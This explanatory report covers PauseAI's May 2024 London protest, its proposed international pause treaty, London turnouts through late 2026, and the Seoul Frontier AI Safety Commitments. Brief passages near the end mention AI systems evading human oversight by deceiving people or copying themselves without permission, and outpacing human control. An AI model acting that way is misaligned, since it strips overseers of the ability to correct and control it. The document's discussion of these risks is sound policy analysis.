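# PauseAI's London protest of May 2024 and the AI Seoul Summit

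## The protest outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

On Monday 13 May 2024 about 20 people stood outside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in central London and called on governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the protest, held protests in twelve other countries the same day. It timed them for the AI Seoul Summit, the second international summit on AI, which South Korea and the UK opened eight days later. PauseAI wanted the governments meeting there to agree a binding treaty to pause development. Instead, 16 companies made voluntary promises at the summit, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

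### PauseAI, frontier AI and the summits

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group is concerned about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. In May 2024 the benchmark was OpenAI's GPT-4, and DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reports that the protesters wanted nobody to train a more powerful model. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that they did not object to more routine AI products.

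PauseAI UK, which organises the London protests, started small. In May 2023 Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart set up a table and a banner outside the King's Cross headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Valentine Jones in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. Stewart organised the event and Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, turned up. "There were just the two of us," he told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

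PauseAI lists fifteen protests between May 2023 and February 2024, six of them in London. The group often protested at government buildings. On 29 June 2023, volunteers went to the Office for AI, a unit inside DSIT, to ask the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for a national pause. Two weeks later they went to the Foreign Office, ahead of a UN Security Council meeting on the risks of AI.

PauseAI planned its protests around the AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 governments, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". PauseAI protested there too. For Seoul, the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* listed a virtual session for leaders on 21 May and an in-person meeting of digital ministers on 22 May, with an agenda covering innovation and inclusivity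 as well as safety. KQED reported that far fewer participants were expected than at Bletchley Park, and that PauseAI feared the summit would achieve little.

### 13 May 2024

DailyAI reported that, according to PauseAI's website, the day's protests aimed to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" going to Seoul to be the adults in the room. That probably explains why the London protesters went to a ministry instead of returning to Google DeepMind. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that DSIT was about to co-host the ministers' meeting, and only states can sign a treaty. In San Francisco, about a dozen protesters stood outside OpenAI's headquarters and addressed its engineers, with signs such as "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience."

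The main account of the London protest comes from a reporter in TIME's London bureau. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, describes "a group of 20 or so" outside the department, chanting "stop the race, it's not safe". She places them in central London without naming a street. (PauseAI had given the department's address as 100 Parliament Street for the protest of June 2023.)

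Three of the protesters gave her quite different reasons for being there. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate who gave a speech, said the companies had proved they can't be trusted by how they treat their workers and by taking other people's work to train their models ("literally stealing it").

Tara Steele, a freelance writer of blogs and search-engine content, said that demand for freelance work had dropped dramatically since ChatGPT came out. But she came mainly because she feared far worse from future frontier models. She pointed to warnings from the heads of AI companies and from winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, which she thought the public had not heard. Experts were divided, however. Gordon noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, saw a risk of human extinction, while the third, Meta's Yann LeCun,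 staunchly disagreed.

Anthony Bailey carried a sign reading "THE HUMAN RACE IS RUSSIAN ROULETTE". He accepted that new AI systems could bring benefits, but he worried that the prospect of immense profit would lead companies to build systems that humans could easily lose control of, unless the danger put people off.

Bailey's argument leads fairly directly to a pause, but the other complaints fit that demand less well. A halt to training models stronger than GPT-4 would have left ChatGPT running, so Steele's clients would not have come back. PauseAI was already attracting people with grievances that its one demand would not settle, and the group later debated how far to welcome them.

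Counts of the wider action vary by source and date. PauseAI's (2024) early draft of the call for the protest listed only San Francisco and Berlin and gave 13 May as a Saturday. Miller, writing shortly before the protest, announced eight cities. Afterwards, DailyAI counted 14 cities and Gordon 13 countries. These two counts agree if exactly one country had two protests, and the United States did have two, in New York and San Francisco. Miller's figure was for planned protests, so more groups probably joined late. Either way, the action had spread since PauseAI's international protest of October 2023, for which the organisers' announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, gave 7 locations in 6 countries. Turnout at each protest was small, though, if the dozen people in San Francisco and 20 in London were typical.

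OpenAI released GPT-4o the same day, presenting it in a livestream while protesters stood outside its San Francisco offices. PauseAI was asking for AI development to stop at the level of GPT-4, and the new model was a faster and more powerful version of GPT-4 with new audio and video abilities. OpenAI did not answer KQED's request for comment. Meindertsma directed his appeal to the summit in Seoul, saying in a statement that the people in the room there were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race".

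### Whether a small protest is worth holding

In an essay he wrote before 13 May, and in the discussion under it, Miller argued that the main purpose of the protests was to build momentum for later.

He believed that nobody else had a plan for the case he feared. Work on AI governance mostly pursued modest goals, and few people were asking how to stop GPT-6, then two generations away, from being built at all. Few researchers in alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend, expected robust solutions by the time its training began. He wanted a fallback, and protest was available. Earlier movements had left detailed instructions for it. It requires no new ideas, unlike technical research, and no one's permission, unlike governance work, which depends on persuading officials.

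He also thought AI was unusually easy to protest against. Climate campaigners ask a society to rebuild its energy system, whereas AI protesters ask it to forgo a technology that does not exist yet and that hardly anyone outside the industry and a circle of policymakers is attached to. Miller conceded that the public might be giving up large benefits, but doubted that many people would be upset about missing benefits they had never had.

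Miller's model of success was the American sugar lobby. A congressman who made a joke at a sugar lobbyist's expense got calls for five weeks from constituents who made pumps or boxes for the industry and from mayors whose towns relied on it. A well-organised minority can keep control of an issue this way without majority enthusiasm. Building one takes time, and Miller expected the public to react too late to a technology that improves exponentially. He predicted that people would at some point realise that AI threatened their jobs, much as they had suddenly noticed AI when ChatGPT appeared, and that a small movement already in place could then absorb them. Meanwhile, each extra protester counted for a lot because there were so few.

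The call for a pause did not depend on a belief that the next model would be fatal. Miller considered an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 acceptable for each new GPT. He guessed that GPT-5 carried roughly that risk, and he would have been content to see it released and development stopped afterward. One reader multiplied the risk by eight billion people, got 800,000 expected deaths, and called the figure wild. Another supporter of a pause put the danger from GPT-5 at around 1 percent, a hundred times higher than Miller's estimate.

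The most serious objection in the comments came from a commenter who thought people overrate what mass activism has done for complicated problems. His example was environmentalism. Although the science there is fairly straightforward and the movement has won a great deal, he was unsure whether its net effect has been good, because it also spent enormous effort fighting nuclear power and genetically modified crops. By contrast, he credited much of the influence on nuclear strategy to sober specialists at places like the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His impression was that protest works best against simple and widespread political oppression, and that progress on technical questions usually comes in other ways.

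Miller called this probably the best argument against PauseAI. His main reply was that the critic was favouring the status quo, and that although a protest movement might go wrong, going without one was more dangerous. He offered counterexamples, including the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement. These are weak because they were campaigns against oppression, where his critic had already granted that protest works. His Covid example was stronger. Experts had made careful arguments about pandemics for years beforehand and institutions had failed to act on them, so good arguments among specialists don't guarantee action either.

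He also argued that a pause is simple to ask for. People don't need to understand alignment to see why making something smarter than themselves might be dangerous, and a group named after its policy is harder to divert from it than one that campaigns for something as broad as environmental justice. This partly answers the objection, but a crowd demanding a stop cannot settle which models to stop or how one country would check on another, and a treaty's success would depend on those questions.

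DailyAI, writing the day after the protest, listed the campaign against genetically modified crops among the cases in which protest had been effective, while Miller's critic listed it among those in which protest had done harm. Both can be right, because a movement can achieve its aims even if those aims are mistaken. When another supporter wrote that anyone could back PauseAI now and drop it later, the critic replied that movements have inertia and that the clout people lend them is hard to take back.

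### London turnouts since 2024

Miller had written that judging AI protests by their present size was like judging AI by its present models. Two years of London turnouts now allow a check on that comparison. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (June 2026) recalled that a year earlier the group's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people. He estimated growth since the group began at very roughly a doubling every seven months.

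Two of the figures below come from Transformer's report on the February 2026 march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Sources differ on the latest figure, which is for PauseAI's march from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives around 1,000 people, while the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

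| Date | Place | People | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind | 2 | Miller, to Foot |
| 13 May 2024 | DSIT | 20 or so | Gordon |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square | around 20 | Valentine Jones |
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind | a few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, joint march | about 300 at peak | Transformer |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | hundreds, or around 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; Mills |

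Turnout did not grow in the nine months after the DSIT protest. The February 2025 protest, held around an AI summit in Paris and again calling for a treaty, also drew about 20 people. Miller has since called it an anomaly, saying that he was busy and put far less work into it, and that attendance always follows the work put into organising. This explanation is candid but hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if turnout depends so heavily on one organiser's free time, the progress of AI explains less of it than he supposed. The February turnout also makes his claim in a PauseAI press release (2026) that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last" hard to defend.

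Attendance jumped on 28 February 2026, at a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI claimed more than 300 people. Pull the Plug, a new group campaigning against the present harms of AI, organised the march jointly with PauseAI and claimed 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a column by Evans (2026), reports about 100 at the opening rally, and a media volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK recalled "thousands". Most of these figures are compatible, since people came and went and Miller tries to count the largest number present at one moment, but "thousands" does not fit with any of the others.

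Miller described the figure of 300 as highly uncertain because this was the group's first protest too large for anyone to see all at once. He also accepted that it overstates PauseAI's own growth, since the two groups turned out in about equal numbers. Still, he thought 150 was a little low for PauseAI's share because many marchers had come for both. The partnership was contentious. Before the march, Miller said that people in AI safety favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they meet partners who do not stress extinction.

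Turnout grew from 20 people in May 2024 to 300 in February 2026, doubling about every five and a half months. If only 150 of the 300 are counted as PauseAI's, the doubling time is a little over seven months. That is close to Miller's estimate, although he has said that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. Growth from 300 at the slower pace would have produced a turnout of about 700 in November 2026. The reported turnout is compatible with that, and well above it if Mills's figure is right.

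Growth also came suddenly, as Miller had predicted in 2024. In September 2026, after news reports of AI agents hacking companies and of a warning that AI might cause human extinction by the end of the decade, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to Foot. It is less clear how much the early protests contributed. People alarmed by the news could join an existing group with an obvious name, which is roughly what Miller had argued for. But PauseAI is no longer their only option. Two weeks after its November march, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion brought hundreds of people to Downing Street for their own march.

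## The demand for a treaty to pause AI

Before the summit, PauseAI set out its demand for a pause treaty in *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, which called the Bletchley declaration an important first step but "far from enough".

### What would stop, and who could restart it

The fullest list of terms is in the October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal, from five months after the protest (PauseAI, 2024). The main terms were probably the same in May. The day after the protest, DailyAI quoted the proposal's case for a global pause and mentioned the international agency. According to Karmactive's *PauseAI protests erupt globally calling for halt on advanced AI development*, PauseAI wanted every UN member state to sign.

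The signatories would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need its approval for any training run above a certain size. PauseAI's example is a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020). A stricter rule would bar anyone from training a general model more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety. It would cover models that had more than a trillion parameters, took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or were likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Each deployment would also need the agency's approval, after independent testers had checked the model for dangerous capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be unaffected.

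PauseAI is less consistent about what would end the pause. On its page for the Seoul summit, the pause lasts until "the risks are better understood". In the October proposal, it lasts until people know how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* calls for development to resume when provably safe AI becomes possible. The protesters told Gordon that companies should first agree to thorough safety evaluations, a much easier condition, although PauseAI itself considers evaluations insufficient. A company might pass an evaluation within weeks, but nobody knows whether a very capable system can be proven safe.

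The pause could become permanent, though PauseAI does not ask for a permanent ban. The group accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. It also distinguishes its demand from the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had called for in an open letter.

Ordinary safety regulation lets AI development continue under conditions. PauseAI supports some rules of this kind, partly because they would slow the industry down. These include making developers liable for crimes people commit with their models and banning training on copyrighted material. The copyright ban would address Gideon Futerman's complaint at the protest about stolen work, but the treaty would not.

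### The three requests of 13 May

For the protest, PauseAI wrote shorter requests to policymakers, companies and summit invitees. In an early draft of the call, it told policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It wanted regulation and hardware restrictions to apply before training starts, because a capability is very difficult to contain once it exists. It asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping. It asked summit invitees to put safety above economic growth.

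PauseAI had already made the request to policymakers in the same words for its October 2023 protest, in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. The final text for May may have differed from the draft, but the live page that DailyAI quoted kept the appeal to ministers to be adults. None of the draft's three requests mentions a treaty, which comes up only through a link to PauseAI's proposal. PauseAI's later *Why we need AI Safety Summits* is more explicit, saying that the protest aimed to get ministers to attend the summit, which some were not planning to do, and to start treaty negotiations toward a pause.

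### Whether the risk justifies stopping

The argument for a treaty is roughly that the risk of continuing is unacceptable, but no company or state will stop alone, so all of them have to stop together. On this view, states can reach and enforce an agreement to do that, and they should begin at a summit.

PauseAI's evidence for the danger is mostly expert opinion. The draft call gave average estimates between 9% and 40% for the chance that AI destroys humanity. In PauseAI's press release for the February 2026 march, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and author of a leading AI textbook, said most experts put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if companies build a superintelligence. But Yann LeCun told Wired in December 2023 that people were exploiting fear of AI and might scare the public away from a technology with many benefits.

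The figures also concern superintelligence, while the treaty would stop the next model. Miller's own guess for GPT-5 was only about 1 in 10,000. Someone could accept Russell's numbers and still want developers to build several more models before pausing.

PauseAI replies with Russell's principle that when a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if it will fall on the earliest possible date. An early pause also leaves some room for imperfect enforcement. This argument is persuasive if waiting does little harm, and PauseAI concedes that it might do a lot. The group cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that concern about AI could become a taboo, so that humanity loses the technology's benefits, including its help against other existential risks. PauseAI proposes to prevent this by stating clearly when development should resume, but its own conditions are not yet clear enough.

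Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes getting round the disagreement with a treaty that would pause AI only when AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. PauseAI's treaty would require developers to stop first and earn the right to resume, whereas this one would let them continue until the institutes object. Sceptics could accept the conditional treaty more easily, but it relies on the institutes recognising the danger in time.

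The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's AI testing body, has moved some way towards such a finding. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes AISI's view that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. PauseAI's first premise therefore has stronger official support than it had in 2024, though AISI's warning is not a recommendation to stop.

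### Why stop together

PauseAI describes the problem as a tragedy of the commons, in which a country gains large benefits from developing AI while the risks fall on everyone. If one country stops, others continue, and a developer with no interest in cooperating might be the first to build AI that matches human abilities. Yet PauseAI also says that individual countries "can and should" pause right now, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are based. These positions are hard to reconcile. A pause by the US alone would probably slow frontier AI more than a pause by any other country, but it would also give others the opening that PauseAI warns about.

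The AI company Anthropic has recently given a rough indication of how far a developer will slow down on its own. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out voluntary steps. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. In *AI*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

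Amodei proposes a voluntary wait, and one at least four times as long if the law would also bind his rivals. That fits PauseAI's premise well, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the voluntary wait may grow.

A joint pause has its own dangers, because chips could keep improving while training stopped. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose's calculation that if chips' performance for the price doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the same money buys 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Companies could use all of that computing as soon as the pause ended, and AI capabilities might jump.

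PauseAI replies that it would also pause relevant hardware improvements, and that the pause should last until safe AI is possible. This meets the objection but makes the treaty much larger, because it would restrain the semiconductor industry as well as a few AI companies.

A pause could also hinder safety research, much of which may depend on studying gradually more capable models. PauseAI would let the agency approve some larger training runs if it could assure their safety. This seems sensible but a little circular, since researchers would most want to study the models whose safety they can't yet assure.

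PauseAI also acknowledges that politicians might adopt a weakened version of its proposal, such as a national pause or an international one without proper enforcement, and that this could be worse than no pause. Its only remedy is to communicate clearly what it wants.

### Enforcing a pause

PauseAI would enforce the treaty mainly by controlling chips. Training frontier AI models takes huge numbers of specialised processors called GPUs, and PauseAI believes that the US, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply tightly enough to keep them from uncooperative states. Inspectors could track chip sales and locations, monitor energy use, and visit data centres and chip factories. PauseAI would also encourage whistleblowers. It thinks economic sanctions might be enough against states that broke the treaty, but it does not rule out military intervention in extreme cases.

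Export controls give much less leverage over the countries that own the supply chain. They can't stop an American company from training on chips in America, so the US would have to let inspectors in. China would have to do the same for the chips it already has. The inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing, because a data centre can run a permitted model one week and train a forbidden one the next. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, to propose an international monitoring body and a ban on large-scale training. He acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

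Small developers are harder to find. PauseAI thinks that groups outside government could not secretly gather the resources to build AI with human-level abilities until at least a decade after the big companies were able to build it, but it gives no calculation for this. In its own proposal, PauseAI also foresees a time when training a potentially superintelligent model costs a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware.

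Better algorithms could bring that time forward without larger training runs. PauseAI included the capability threshold to catch models that are small but dangerous, and it admits that this threshold is tricky to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict before training. It would therefore also consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, much as states restrict illegal pornography. It concedes that software is harder to trace than hardware.

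Chip controls could plausibly hold back large secret projects for some years. But the longer a pause lasted, the more it would depend on restricting research and publication, which is a far less attractive demand to make of a democracy than data centre inspections.

### From a summit to a treaty

PauseAI argued that treaties require countries to meet and negotiate, so a pause had to begin at a summit. It wanted the attendees to spend a few days learning about AI, starting with neural networks, and to finish by negotiating the treaty. The Seoul programme was far too short for that.

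By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) conceded that the summits had not been effective at producing anything legally binding. It wanted a new treaty process that involved both the US and China, moved faster than the years treaties usually take, and gave no single country a veto. It also said the process needed support from all countries. These demands conflict because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so either a group of states goes ahead and pressures the rest, or every holdout has some power to delay.

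### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, PauseAI's main precedent, took the first of these routes. About two dozen states and the European Community signed it in 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. They first agreed to halve consumption and later to phase the chemicals out. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave them a reason to join, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries with the costs. Nearly every state eventually joined.

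Some of the Montreal Protocol's history favours PauseAI. Governments acted before they had certainty. Scientists had warned about CFCs since 1974, but the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute when negotiations began. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and frontier AI likewise depends on a few companies and even fewer chip suppliers. Limits on chip exports could serve the same purpose as the protocol's trade rules. But the history also suggests that PauseAI would do better to start with the states that matter most than to require every UN member to sign.

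The main differences are in what the parties had to give up. CFCs had substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international controls while it was developing replacements to sell. PauseAI would still allow narrow AI, which would preserve some of the benefits, but a company racing to build general AI has no safe equivalent to sell. Governments also didn't fear that a rival's refrigerants would give it a military advantage, as they might with AI. Finally, scientists could measure the ozone layer, whereas the probability of losing control of a future AI system is a matter of judgement.

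Meindertsma also pointed Karmactive to the treaty against blinding laser weapons. It is a closer match in one respect, because states agreed to it in 1995, before armies had made much use of such weapons. But states gave up little by signing, because their armies had other weapons. A stronger precedent would be a ban on something that governments expected to be decisive.

### The demand in late 2026

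PauseAI UK's current proposal gives the agency more power. Miller wrote in June 2026 that an international AI Safety Agency should decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems. Any large enough group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, so countries that feared exclusion could bargain for a share of the benefits. Democracies could also block a system if they believed an authoritarian state would use it against its own people. Once researchers had solved alignment, the agency would control any superhuman AI before its deployment and could use it to enforce the agreement.

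That last power is surprising because PauseAI had earlier distanced itself from proposals to centralise AI development in one organisation, arguing that this creates a single point of failure. An agency in charge of every superhuman AI seems open to the same objection. Miller generally defers to organisations such as MIRI for draft treaty texts and the details of enforcement, so their drafts may address the problem better.

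PauseAI has also changed the level at which it wants development to stop. In 2025 it stopped defining that level by comparison with GPT-4 and instead used a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. In September 2026 Miller told Foot that the group was "just asking not to develop the next generation of AI", which would allow models that the 2024 treaty would have prevented. Mills reports that protesters at the march of 21 November demanded a formal moratorium on advanced AI, while Anadolu Ajansı describes speakers calling on the government for stricter regulation. PauseAI UK is asking for both, since it is also campaigning for a liability law, which Miller considers the most useful legislation that Britain could realistically pass soon.

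The 2024 request to companies has had a partial answer. According to PauseAI's February 2026 press release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause in principle, and the marchers asked other company heads to do the same. Such support is easy to give because it commits a company to nothing while its rivals continue. But it is what PauseAI asked for, and PauseAI's own argument gives little reason to expect much more from a company acting alone.

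Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than pause it. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop, and when he saw the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

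Burnham sounded more alarmed on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee about AISI's letter. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham says that some people in the AI labs had told the government that intervention was needed. His plan is a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good. The compact would be international safety regulation and does not include a halt to training.

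In September, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their own bill to ban superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, Reason magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). This brings it closer to PauseAI's demand than a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave companies free to keep approaching it. The bill has not become law.

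China's agreement would matter at least as much. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering", and President Donald Trump played down the danger, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping nevertheless discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, though neither side announced anything that would stop a training run. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters the two sides had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks.

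## What the companies promised at Seoul, compared with a pause

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris. That raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three, according to MLex (2025). DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had just caused Nvidia's share price to fall sharply, did not join.

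### The eight paragraphs

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it would measure and limit severe risks from its models, before the Paris summit. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V concern the management of risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. In plain words, the companies promised to:

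- I. assess the risks of their models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- II. set risk thresholds, and check whether a model has crossed one or is getting close;
- III. explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by guarding its weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it);
- IV. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
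- V. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
- VI. follow paragraphs I to V, and assign people and resources to the work;
- VII. tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit;
- VIII. explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks and to check that the company follows its framework.

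Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out on the day, in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, that paragraph VIII commits the companies to explain whether outsiders are involved, but not to involve them. A company could comply by announcing that no outsiders are involved.

The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as hiring people to attack their models in search of weaknesses. One of these practices is developing and deploying frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges, which a company could hardly do during a pause.

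### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Under paragraph II, a threshold is the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". It should explain its choice and give examples of intolerable situations. It can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or expected use, as long as it is possible to tell when a model has crossed it.

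This leaves a lot of room, as later frameworks show. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected their wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model already gave novices dangerous help, a new model with the same ability would still cross OpenAI's threshold, but it might not cross Meta's, because attackers could already get that help elsewhere.

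Paragraph IV contains the promise closest to a pause. A company whose model reaches a threshold may develop it further or deploy it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk that low, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The company makes this assessment itself, often as a matter of judgement. When a company defines its threshold by a dangerous ability, a filter that blocks harmful requests doesn't remove the ability, so the company has to decide whether the filter is good enough. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the release of a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

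Companies can also revise their frameworks, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revision is sensible because the science of testing models is young, but being free to revise also lets a company move a threshold that its model is approaching.

### The same model under a treaty

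The table compares the Commitments with the treaty in PauseAI's proposal of October 2024.

| | The Commitments | PauseAI's pause treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The companies that chose to sign, and only morally | Member states, and through them every developer on their territory |
| Who sets the threshold | Each company | The treaty, at about the level of GPT-4 |
| Who judges whether a model crosses it | The company | An international agency |
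| Default | Continue, unless the company finds an intolerable risk that it cannot reduce | Stop, unless the developer can guarantee safety |
| What follows a broken promise | Nothing in the text | Probably economic sanctions, with force as a last resort |

Suppose a company that signed the Seoul commitments wanted to train a general-purpose model in late 2024 using 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, three times the limit in PauseAI's proposed treaty. Under the treaty, the company would need the agency's approval before starting. The agency would refuse unless the company could guarantee the model's safety, which nobody knew how to do, so the company could not train the model.

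Under the Commitments, the company could start training without anyone's permission. It might set a threshold close to one Anthropic has used: a model that significantly helps people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If its tests found no such ability, it could release the model. If they did, the company might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users and tighten its security, then release the model once it judged the remaining risk low enough. It would have to stop only if its testers kept getting past the safeguards and it had no way to fix them.

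The two schemes therefore have the same result only when the safeguards fail, and even then the treaty stops the model earlier. By the time the company has its test results, the dangerous model is already on its servers. Someone could steal it, or employees could use it to help build the next one. Stein-Perlman regretted that the Commitments do not cover such internal use. A competitor with a laxer threshold could also release an equally capable model.

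The case for the treaty's answer depends mostly on how reliable the tests are. If they are reliable, the treaty would sometimes block a useful, harmless model without improving safety. If they miss dangerous abilities, a company could release a dangerous model in good faith. According to ITPro, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, have warned that existing tests are easy to manipulate and that small changes to a model can have big consequences.

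The condition protesters gave Gordon on 13 May was thorough safety evaluations, which is closer to the Commitments than to PauseAI's own treaty. By that standard, the Commitments mainly lack a compulsory outside examiner, since under paragraph I, companies are to consider external test results only "as appropriate".

The treaty would also cover smaller models, whereas the Commitments apply only to frontier AI. If the agency adopted PauseAI's example threshold of a billion parameters, a developer would need its approval to train a model small enough to run on a phone. The Commitments' narrower scope seems more sensible for 2024.

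### What the governments agreed

The governments at Seoul accepted no limits on AI development. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. They called for more international cooperation and wrote that they "note" the Commitments, but did not undertake to enforce them (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They also said they intended to build a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test and study advanced models. CSIS considered the summit's substantive results to be the spread of these institutes and their plan to cooperate.

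On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They said a model could pose severe risks if, for example, it could help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight by means such as deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

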